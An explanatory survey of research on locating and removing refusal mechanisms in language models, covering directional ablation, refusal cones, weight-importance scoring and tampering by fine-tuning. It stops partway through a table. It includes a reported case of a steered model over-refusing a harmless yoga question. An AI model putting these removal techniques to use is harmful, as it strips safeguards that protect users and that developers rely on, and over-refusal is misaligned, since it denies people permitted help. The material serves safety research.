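# The removal of safety components that interpretability tools find in trained language models

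## What a safety component is, and who could remove it

A safety component is an identifiable part of a trained language model that the model's safe behaviour depends on. It can be a pattern in the numbers the model computes while processing a request, a small set of the numbers it learned in training, or a feature that a monitoring tool reads. Interpretability researchers, who study how these models work internally, look for such parts to learn why a chatbot declines some requests and answers others. An adversary who can edit the model may be able to use their findings to remove the parts.

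In the best-known case, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that 13 open chat models largely stopped refusing harmful requests once the researchers deleted one pattern from each. The result left open whether every safeguard that can be located can also be removed, and whether a model with safety built in during training would resist removal better.

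### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each of its activations is 4,096 numbers long.

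Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token's list separately. Both parts compute a new list of the same length and add it to the old one. In symbols, leaving out some details, the activation $x_i$ of token $i$ changes within one layer as follows:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

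Researchers call the running list the residual stream because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a communication channel that all the layers share. Later layers can read whatever an early layer writes there, unless something in between cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token.

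Suppose the lists were only three numbers long, and that for the last token of some request the activation is (7, 1, 2). The activation changes from one request to the next, but the weights, which are the numbers that training sets, stay the same. A neuron, which is a single unit inside the MLP, multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A neuron with the weights (1, −2, 0) gets 7 − 2 = 5. If the function leaves positive numbers unchanged, the neuron then adds five times another fixed list, say (0.2, 0, 0.4), to the stream, and (7, 1, 2) becomes (8, 1, 4).

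A direction is a mixture of the activation's entries in fixed proportions, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0), rather than a single unit. Multiplying entry by entry and adding shows how far an activation extends along the direction. For the activation (7, 1, 2), this gives 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. Deleting the direction means subtracting five times (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is (3, 4, 0), and leaves (4, −3, 2). The same sum is now 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, and the third entry is unchanged. In the 4,096-number model, the same subtraction would remove one dimension and leave 4,095, so a deletion could change one behaviour drastically and barely affect the rest. Arditi and colleagues point to earlier work in which directions matched human concepts better than single neurons did, which is why much of the search for safety components has focused on directions.

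### Where refusal comes from

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in text totaling trillions of tokens. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that most of the model's core knowledge comes from this stage. After pretraining, the model can continue text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant.

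Developers then train the model further on conversations, so that it follows instructions, and on examples that teach it to refuse harmful requests. A refusal is an answer that declines to do what the user asked, often with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". The model learns to refuse after it has acquired its knowledge, and Casper and colleagues note that this knowledge is hard to remove. So a model that refuses to explain something dangerous may well still have the information, and an adversary who disables the refusal does not have to teach it anything.

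### Finding a part, and building one in

Arditi and colleagues worked post hoc, searching for a refusal direction in finished models that nobody had designed to have one. The alternative is intrinsic design, which builds a property in during training through the choice of data, training method or architecture. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for interpretability in general in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They count a method as intrinsic if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing such a part directly changes the output. The distinction is also useful for safety. However, if a part is designed to be readable and to control the output, an adversary can find it without any research, so intrinsic design does not by itself prevent tampering.

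Post hoc work can establish three different things about a part, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

- Its location. A probe, for example, is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present at that place.
- The model's dependence on it. Gao and colleagues stress that probes pick up correlations and do not establish that the model uses what the probe reads. For that, researchers have to intervene: change the part and see whether the behaviour changes.
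- An explanation of what it represents and how it works. Arditi and colleagues intervened in both directions, deleting the pattern to stop refusals and adding it to cause them, yet they concede that its meaning remains unclear. It might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing that has a neat name.

For an adversary the first two are enough. Nobody needs to know what a direction means in order to delete it.

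### Ablation and fine-tuning

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses "tampering" for changes to a model's weights or activations, as opposed to changes in what a user types.

Ablation means deleting or zeroing a part. It began as a research method, in which researchers removed an organ to learn what it does. The three-number subtraction above ablates a direction, and researchers also ablate neurons and individual weights. An ablation of activations lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it while the model runs. But Arditi and colleagues showed that ablating a direction is equivalent to a particular change to the weights, so anyone who can edit the weights can make the deletion permanent.

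Fine-tuning means resuming training on new examples. The training algorithm determines which weights to change and by how much, usually changing a great many of them slightly. The person who runs it does not need to know where the safeguard is, or whether it is in any one place. Hiding or scattering a component therefore does not obviously hinder an adversary who fine-tunes, although it obstructs one who wants to ablate the component.

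Tampering can be accidental. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for tampering, distinguishes malicious tampering from cases in which a developer adapts a model to an innocent task and unintentionally weakens its safeguards. Casper and colleagues list other interventions that can impair safety, including pruning (removing weights to shrink a model), quantisation (storing the weights less precisely) and merging two models into one.

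### Who is in a position to tamper

An adversary's options depend mostly on who holds the weights. Anyone can download and edit the weights of an open-weight model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users can reach it only through the channels the provider offers.

| Adversary | Can ablate a component? | Can fine-tune? | Do the provider's filters and monitoring apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
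| Holder of open weights | Yes | Yes, on any data | No |
| Thief of a hosted model's weights | Yes | Yes, on any data | No |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | No | Yes, on data the provider accepts | Yes |
| User who can only write prompts | No | No | Yes |

People who hold open weights face the fewest restrictions on removing safety components. A developer may ship a filter alongside the model to catch harmful requests, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone running the model can trivially switch it off. The developer also cannot take back a release. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The International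 AI Safety Report (2025) put the capabilities of open-weight models less than a year behind those of the leading closed models.

An adversary who stole the weights of a private model would have the same powers over that model, which might also be a stronger one. In a study, the research organisation RAND warned that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". In its summary *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. The potential attackers range from opportunistic criminals to nation states.

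A customer of a fine-tuning service cannot access the weights directly. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the provider's system. The customer therefore cannot ablate a chosen direction, but the service is designed to let customers change the model's behaviour by example, so the provider has to rely on screening the data and monitoring the results. OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company closed the service to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 restricted it to those that had recently used a fine-tuned model. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers cannot start new training jobs, but their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

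Someone who can only write prompts cannot remove a component, but may find wording under which it fails to act. The International AI Safety Report says that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have 10 attempts. Prompt attacks are a separate subject, but tampering experiments have some bearing on them. Testing a model with prompts reveals only the worst behaviour that the testers happened to find, so the true worst case may be worse. Che and colleagues found that the success of several kinds of tampering correlated with the success of prompt attacks held back for testing, and that fine-tuning was usually more successful than the best of those attacks. A tampering test can therefore give a cautious estimate of how vulnerable even a hosted model is to prompt attacks.

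### How researchers score a removal

The oldest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Arditi and colleagues computed it, as many before them had, by searching each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method takes little computation, but it counts any answer without these phrases as a non-refusal, even if the answer is useless. They therefore also used a second model, Llama Guard 2, to label each answer safe or unsafe.

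A harm score tries to measure usefulness to the person asking. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have a language model judge whether an answer is a refusal, and how specific and how convincing it is, each on a scale that they convert to run from 0 to 1. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

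where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer that does not refuse, and that rates 0.75 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing, scores 0.625. Any refusal scores 0. When the researchers compared automatic scores with human ratings of 1,361 answers, searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average on the same 0-to-1 scale, and their own grader by 0.01.

A broken model might respond to every request with "of the table of of the". It never apologises, so a search for stock phrases gives it a refusal rate of zero, as if someone had removed all its safeguards. Its answers are neither specific nor convincing, so its harm score is (1 − 0) × (0 + 0)/2 = 0, which makes it look perfectly safe. Neither score shows whether a safeguard is still in place. A test of retained ability, such as exam questions or an ordinary conversation, would show that the model is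 broken.

Che and colleagues tested eight methods for making a model forget hazardous biology, and after each they tried to bring the knowledge back. Under the most effective tampering, the TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) model rose only to 36% on a biology test, while the models from the other seven methods reached between 57% and 71%. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may be damage to the model, which scored 0.12 for conversation, against 0.78 for the original, and often struggled to produce fluent text.

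Attackers can make the same mistake. When Hossain and colleagues tuned an attack on the open model Qwen3-8B only to raise its harm score, the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, fell from 59% to 18%. The model readily complied with harmful requests but was no longer much good at any task, including harmful ones. They therefore count tampering as successful only if harmful compliance rises while general ability largely survives. In their main comparison, they allowed a relative drop of at most 10% on the exam. Tamper resistance should likewise be measured by how much tampering a safeguard withstands while the model stays useful.

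Researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that turned down every request would have a perfect refusal rate and a harm score of zero. Arditi and colleagues induced over-refusal in Gemma 7B by adding the refusal direction to its activations. When they then asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

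## The refusal direction

### Two averages and a subtraction

A model that declines one request and answers another must compute something different in the two cases. To find the difference, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average each set's activations at the same layer and the same point in the text, and subtract one average from the other. The result is the difference in means, $d$:

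$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Each $\mu$ is an average activation, and $\lVert d \rVert$ is the length of $d$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing $d$ by its length gives $r$, which points the same way and has length 1. A single activation also reflects a request's topic, length and wording, but much of that cancels out when averaged over many requests, leaving any systematic differences between the two sets.

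Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce (7, 4) and (9, 6), which average to (8, 5). Two harmless requests produce (5, 1) and (3, 3), which average to (4, 2). Then $d$ = (8, 5) − (4, 2) = (4, 3). Dividing $d$ by its length, √(16 + 9) = 5, gives $r$ = (0.8, 0.6).

Directional ablation is the subtraction from the earlier three-number example. In symbols, it turns an activation $x$ into

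$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x)$$

For the harmful request at (7, 4), $r \cdot x$ is 0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 4 = 8. Subtracting 8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (6.4, 4.8) leaves (0.6, −0.8). The same formula takes both the harmful average (8, 5) and the harmless average (4, 2) to (0.48, −0.64), because the two averages differ only along $d$, the direction being removed. Individual requests still differ from one another, but harmful and harmless requests no longer differ on average at that layer.

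Ablation also changes harmless requests. In the example, the harmful average extended 9.4 along $r$ and the harmless average 4.4. Ablation reduces both to 0, which is not the normal value for harmless requests, so researchers have to check that the model still handles ordinary requests properly. The opposite operation, activation addition, adds $d$ itself, which moves the harmless average from (4, 2) to (8, 5), where the harmful average was. If the direction controls refusal, the model should now refuse harmless requests.

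The difference in means picks up every systematic difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. If the harmful examples were mostly about chemistry and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, $d$ would partly be a chemistry direction. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found this kind of contamination in refusals that Qwen3-1.7B gives when it lacks the answer. The raw difference in means captured the topic of the question and how current it was, while a trained probe mostly picked out a refusal's opening words.

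### The 2024 experiments

Arditi and colleagues applied the method to 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (weights). For each model, they computed candidate directions at many points and kept the one that best turned refusal off and on in a small trial set while changing little else. Then they ran two tests on new requests.

In the first test, the researchers ablated the direction at every layer while each model responded to 100 harmful instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, but with the direction ablated, refusal rates fell sharply and the models gave unsafe answers. The researchers concluded that the direction is necessary for refusal. In the second test, they added the direction at a single layer while each model responded to 100 harmless instructions. The models began to refuse these too, so the researchers concluded that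 the direction is also sufficient for refusal.

Both words are slightly stronger than the tests warrant. An experiment that finds one part whose removal stops a behaviour does not show how many other parts would have the same effect. The researchers chose each direction for its effect on refusal, so its success on new requests shows that such a direction exists but gives little evidence about whether it is the only one. They describe the paper as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to find the direction.

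The deletion did little visible damage. For the largest model in each family, scores on three standard exams of knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. This drop is not very surprising, because TruthfulQA's questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

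Erasing the refusal direction was much less effective in two Llama-2 models when they had their default system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before a conversation, as operators usually do. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 7B with the direction permanently erased from its weights gave a harmful answer 22.6% of the time with the system prompt and 79.9% of the time without it. The gap was slightly wider in the 70-billion-parameter version, at 4.4% with the prompt and 62.9% without it. Qwen 7B showed almost no gap, at 79.2% with the prompt and 74.8% without it.

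Further checks suggested that the difference between the Llama 2 and Qwen models did not come from the content of their default system prompts, although Llama 2's contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal. The two families may instead respond differently to system-level instructions in general. Either way, the Llama 2 models could still avoid giving harmful answers after the direction was removed, if something else in the input pushed them that way. This weakens the claim that the direction is necessary. The remaining effect of the system prompt gives no protection in practice, because anyone who has the weights can leave the prompt out.

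These models are now old, but the basic effect has held up in later ones. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, repeated the ablation on Llama-3.1-8B. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%, and refusals of harmless ones stayed at zero. Because the model still refused a fifth of the harmful requests, the result is better evidence that one direction controls most refusals than that it controls all of them. Most of the work since 2024 has used models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, and it is unclear how well the finding carries over to the largest current systems.

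### Recognising harm and declining to help

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represents refusal or something like "harm". The two normally go together because a well-behaved model refuses harmful requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated them by looking at cases where the model mistakenly accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

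Researchers read activations at the last token of the user's request and again a few tokens later, at the end of the whole input, after the fixed markers that close the user's turn. At the first position, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, and a harmful request that the model went on to accept still lay near other harmful requests. At the second position, activations clustered by whether the model was about to refuse, and the same request lay near the harmless ones that the model accepted. Harm and refusal therefore appear to occupy different directions.

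Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not distinguish their effects. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to harmless instructions, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. The answer changed from "No" to "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction, but generally stayed "No" when they added the refusal direction. They took this as evidence that only the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment of the request.

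In the LessWrong comments on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that a model which says "No" has answered the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems to work at a shallow level by bringing out refusal words, and that without the forced choice the model sometimes declined and sometimes answered something like "No". The objection weakens half of the test, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a typical word of refusal. It has much less force against the other half, because a direction that merely produced refusal words should not have produced "Certainly".

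If the separation is real, ablating the refusal direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests but leaves it able to recognise them. A later defence, *HARC* (2026), builds on this by training the harmfulness and refusal directions to work together. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do, which would make refusal easier to remove by ablating a single direction.

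### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea of a single refusal direction more directly in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They searched for directions with gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections also used to train models, instead of subtracting averages. The search rewarded directions that caused refusals when added and stopped them when ablated, and penalised any change in the answers to harmless requests.

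The directions found this way stopped refusals about as well as the difference in means and did less damage. Ablating the difference in means lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it to 56.7. Across seven models, the average loss was about 40% smaller with the optimised directions. Part of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw probably came from ablating other content that the difference in means had picked up, rather than from the loss of refusal itself.

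The researchers then looked for whole regions of effective directions. A cone, in their sense, consists of every mixture of a few basic directions with no negative amounts:

$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\}$$

leaving out the case in which all the amounts are zero. The basic directions $b_i$ are at right angles to one another. With $b_1$ = (1, 0) and $b_2$ = (0, 1), the cone contains (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). If a cone controls refusal, then so does any direction inside it, and there are infinitely many.

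Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions at random from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as the cone gained dimensions, especially in small models. Larger models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one).

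A search through thousands of dimensions might find directions that break refusal but that the model never uses. To test for this, the researchers changed only the input and found that they could suppress one of their new directions. The model then complied about as often as when they ablated that direction, so ordinary processing can affect at least that one. They concede that their searches may have been steered towards similar mechanisms, because all of them used the same target answers, which the researchers had produced by intervening on the difference in means.

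### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as missing information or a task beyond their abilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate difference in means for each of 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance. The categories covered requests for hate speech, help with crimes, and unqualified professional advice, as well as incomplete requests, questions that treat the model as a human being, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

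They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. For directions of length 1, it equals the sum of entry-by-entry products used above. Typical values in Gemma 2 9B were between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were close to 0. The directions also fell into groups, with those for safety refusals closer to one another than to those for refusals over ability or missing information.

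The 11 directions had similar effects, however, when added to the activations of Gemma 2 9B. On a test set of 200 requests, each direction made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The style of refusal varied. A direction derived from questions about the model's human qualities led it to stress that it was not human, and one derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control for whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how it refuses.

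Part of this agreement comes from the strength of the intervention, because any two directions will look alike once a model refuses nearly everything. When the researchers varied the strength, they found much the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals across directions, although the non-safety directions took effect more gradually. There were exceptions, such as the direction from incomplete requests, which left Qwen 7B's refusal rate at 50%, the rate built into the test set.

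To examine the directions in finer detail, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a small core of features shared by all 11 kinds and many others that belonged to only one or a few, such as those for legal disclaimers.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a similar result with better-matched examples. They wrote 213 sets of four requests on the same topic and in nearly the same words. In each set, one request was unanswerable, one was unsafe, and two were acceptable versions of these. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. These values are higher than most of those Joad and colleagues reported,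 possibly because matching the topics removed unrelated content from the averages.

Son and colleagues also report that each direction had a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between the two, and call the shared part dominant. These figures add no evidence beyond the cosine, because they follow from it mathematically. A cosine of 0.70 always gives √((1 + 0.70)/2) = 0.92, and even two unrelated directions, at right angles, would give 0.71. A stronger finding is that a probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, while a probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only about 60% accuracy. The components specific to each kind of refusal became distinct only in the last layers. The researchers suggest that a model first selects refusal and then selects the reason it will give.

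The idea of a shared refusal direction fits unwanted refusals less well. Maskey and colleagues studied harmless tasks with sensitive content, such as translating an alarming sentence, and found that the direction for unwanted refusals varied from task to task. At one of the later layers, its cosine similarity with the ordinary refusal direction was 0.41. Ablating the ordinary direction reduced wanted refusals more than unwanted ones, so it is a poor method for developers who only want to reduce unwanted refusals.

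### How different directions can have the same effect

A small invented example shows how all these findings could come from one mechanism. Suppose that an activation has two numbers, that later layers produce a refusal whenever the first exceeds 3, and that the second affects only the wording. The directions $a$ = (0.8, 0.6) and $b$ = (0.8, −0.6) look quite different, since their cosine similarity is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

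Adding five times $a$ to an activation of (0, 0) gives (4, 3), and adding five times $b$ gives (4, −3). The model refuses in both cases but in different words, so someone who only counted refusals would conclude that $a$ and $b$ were the same.

Ablation is more sensitive to the choice of direction. Suppose a harmful request has the activation (5, 0). Deleting $a$ removes 4 × (0.8, 0.6) and leaves (1.8, −2.4). The first number is now below 3, so the model answers. Deleting $b$ instead leaves (1.8, 2.4), with the same result. But if a more blatant request starts at (10, 0), deleting $a$ leaves the first number at 3.6, and the model still refuses. Only deleting (1, 0), which points along the average of $a$ and $b$, always brings the first number to zero.

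If a model's refusal depends on one direction and an experimenter ablates another at cosine $c$ to it, a share of $1 - c^2$ of the refusal signal survives. That share is 36% at a cosine of 0.8 and 75% at a cosine of 0.5. When steering by adding a direction, an experimenter can compensate for a poor match by adding more of it, but ablation has no strength to adjust. Steering experiments will therefore tend to make refusal look simpler than ablation experiments do.

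Every direction between $a$ and $b$ also stops the refusal at (5, 0), so a single mechanism can produce a whole cone, and the number of effective directions need not equal the number of mechanisms. However, a large cone in which every direction worked well would be hard to explain with one linear mechanism. If a cone has five basis directions at right angles, their squared cosines with the direction the model reads add up to at most 1, so at least one of them removes no more than a fifth of the signal. This agrees with the decline Wollschläger and colleagues saw in the weakest directions of their larger cones.

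Perpendicular directions do not necessarily correspond to separate mechanisms either. Deleting a direction at one layer leaves the component along any perpendicular direction unchanged at that layer. But a later layer can read the first direction and write along the second, so deleting the first at an early layer can weaken the second in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this between the difference in means and a direction they had optimised under the constraint that it be perpendicular to the difference in means. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that deleting either direction leave the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer they track. They found several refusal directions that nearly met this standard, each less effective than the one before.

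### What survives when one direction is gone

The competing accounts make different predictions about a model that has lost one direction.

| Account | Expected result of deleting one direction |
| --- | --- |
| One direction controls refusal | Nearly all refusals stop, whatever their grounds, and further deletions add little |
| Several independent mechanisms contribute | Refusals fall partway, and each further deletion lowers them again |
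| A shared core has specific parts attached | Deleting the core stops most refusals, while deleting one kind's direction leaves many of the others |
| Harmfulness is separate from refusal | Refusals stop, but a probe can still read that the request is harmful |

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether refusal in Gemma 2 2B involves several mechanisms by deleting the independent directions they had found together. The model answered a larger share of harmful requests with each added direction. With four deleted, the share exceeded that from deleting the difference-in-means direction, and it then levelled off. Deleting several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase. The researchers interpreted the rise as evidence that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

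The combined deletion suggests that the directions are separate mechanisms, but a single mechanism could produce the same result. In the example above, deleting several perpendicular directions that each partly match the one the model reads would also remove more of the signal each time. The evidence for separate mechanisms therefore comes mainly from the stricter independence test, and the combined deletion covers only one small model. The directions also do not appear to be backups for one another, because deleting any single one had an effect. If each could sustain refusal alone, those deletions would have changed nothing.

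The results of Joad and colleagues best fit a shared core. For each deletion, they counted how many harmful requests the models had previously refused but no longer did. Deleting any one of the 11 individual directions reversed 0% to 14% of refusals in Gemma 2, 14% to 39% in Llama 3, and 1% to 74% in Qwen. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81%, 70% and 87% respectively. In the invented example, $a$ and $b$ stand for the individual directions, and their average stands for the mixed one.

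These numbers are evidence against the idea that any direction found by contrasting refused and accepted requests will work. But the mixed direction is still a single direction, and deleting it removed most refusals in three models, which is close to what Arditi and colleagues originally claimed.

The individual direction from ordinary safety refusals reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals, which is puzzling because Arditi and colleagues had obtained large effects from a very similar contrast in two of the same model families. Joad and colleagues also write that deleting this direction made safety refusals fall sharply but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on the non-safety kinds. The 2% to 14% figures come from a pool that mixes all the kinds, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but probably not all of it. The estimate of a refusal direction evidently depends considerably on the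 examples used to compute it.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and found that the written reasoning could itself sustain a refusal. Steering against the refusal direction had a limited effect when the original reasoning was kept, and a much larger one when the model wrote new reasoning under the intervention. The earlier reasoning is unlikely to hinder someone who has permanently edited the weights, because the edited model writes all its reasoning after the change.

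Zhao and colleagues' evidence on the last account in the table comes from fine-tuning instead of ablation. After they trained models to accept harmful instructions, the internal signal of harmfulness remained largely unchanged. Ablating the refusal direction and then repeating their question about harm would test the prediction more directly.

### Models without attention

Everything so far concerns transformers. State-space models such as Falcon-Mamba keep a running summary of the text and update it with each token, instead of using attention. If the refusal direction were a by-product of attention, these models should lack one.

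Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found a refusal direction in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model without attention, that corresponds to the one in the transformer Llama-3.1-8B. They ran both models on the same requests and looked for a rotation that would line up the two sets of activations. Using a rotation matters because a more flexible mapping might construct the target model's refusal direction from unrelated activations. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so it can only turn the space as a whole. As a check, they fitted a rotation to mismatched requests and found that a harm probe carried over from the transformer did no better than chance.

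They next took Llama's refusal direction, rotated it into Falcon-Mamba and deleted it there. The share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer rose from 10.5% to 44.0%, slightly more than the 41.5% they got by deleting Falcon-Mamba's own direction. They did the same with RWKV-6, a recurrent model that passes information along differently, and with Zamba2-7B, a hybrid of state-space and attention layers.

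| Model and place of deletion | Unsafe answers before | After deleting Llama's direction | After deleting a random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space part | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention part | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The random direction went through the same mapping, so deleting it shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. In Falcon-Mamba and the state-space part of Zamba2, deleting the refusal direction had a clearly larger effect than deleting the random one. The evidence is weaker for RWKV-6, where deleting a random direction produced unsafe answers to almost a third of the requests, so over half of the apparent effect may not be specific to refusal. In Zamba2's attention part, the difference was too small to be decisive.

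Transfer from Falcon-Mamba to Llama also worked, this time with a more flexible mapping. Deleting Llama's own refusal direction raised its unsafe answers from 2.5% to 50.5%, but deleting the one mapped from Falcon-Mamba raised them to 79.0%. Evidently, a model's own difference in means is not always the best estimate of what controls its refusals, as Wollschläger and colleagues had found with a different method.

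Bosco and Srinivasan think part of the reason is where the direction is measured. They argue for estimating it from what a layer computes before adding it to the residual stream. When they used directions from the accumulated stream to strengthen refusal, the models often produced repetitive text, except within a narrow range of strengths. But Arditi and colleagues took their directions from the accumulated stream and still induced refusals in all 13 of their models, so the recommendation may apply less generally than Bosco and Srinivasan suggest.

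The similarity between architectures has at least two possible explanations. Any model that learns to refuse may develop much the same internal arrangement, or these particular models may be similar because their developers trained them on overlapping text and similar examples of refusal. The experiments compare finished models without controlling for their training data, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

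## Safety-critical weights and neurons

Directions describe activations, which exist only while a model is running. The weights produce these activations, so refusal must also depend on some of the weights, and researchers have tried to find which ones. Testing the weights by deleting them one at a time is impractical, because even a small chat model such as Llama-2 7B has almost 7 billion of them.

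### Scoring a single weight

The mathematics of training offers a shortcut. Developers train a model by lowering its loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts a given response to a given prompt:

$$L(x) = -\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The gradient measures, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model are enough to compute it for all the weights.

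Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its slope is 0.4. Setting the weight to zero lowers it by 0.5, so the loss should change by about −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, took the size of this estimate, ignoring its sign, and averaged it over many examples:

$$I(w) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \left|\, w \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w} \right|$$

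The score estimates how much the weight matters for refusing when the examples are refusals of harmful requests, and for general ability when they are ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly with each weight, which can be badly wrong. If the loss were (w − 2)² and the weight were 2, the slope and the score would both be zero, yet setting the weight to zero would raise the loss by 4. Trained models tend to be near such a minimum when the loss is averaged over examples, so it helps to take the absolute value of each example's score before averaging. Otherwise, slopes of +0.3 and −0.3 on two examples would cancel. The score also considers each weight separately, so two weights that can substitute for each other may both score low even if removing both would stop the behaviour.

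The loss also requires a fixed target response. Shi, Jin and colleagues, in *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks*, consider this a serious limit of gradient methods, because open-ended answers have no single correct wording. It probably matters less for refusals, which are formulaic. Wei and colleagues used refusals the model had written and got similar results whether they scored the whole refusal or only its opening judgement, such as "I am sorry".

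### The set difference

A weight can matter for refusals simply because it matters for everything the model does. To write "I can't help with fraud", a model has to understand the request and produce a grammatical sentence, as well as recognise that fraud is harmful. Wei and colleagues therefore listed the weights with the highest safety scores and, separately, those with the highest ability scores. They then took the set difference, keeping only the weights that were on the safety list and not on the ability list.

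An invented model with six weights shows the effect. Each score is the weight multiplied by the slope, without its sign.

| Weight | Value | Slope on refusals | Safety score | Slope on ordinary tasks | Ability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
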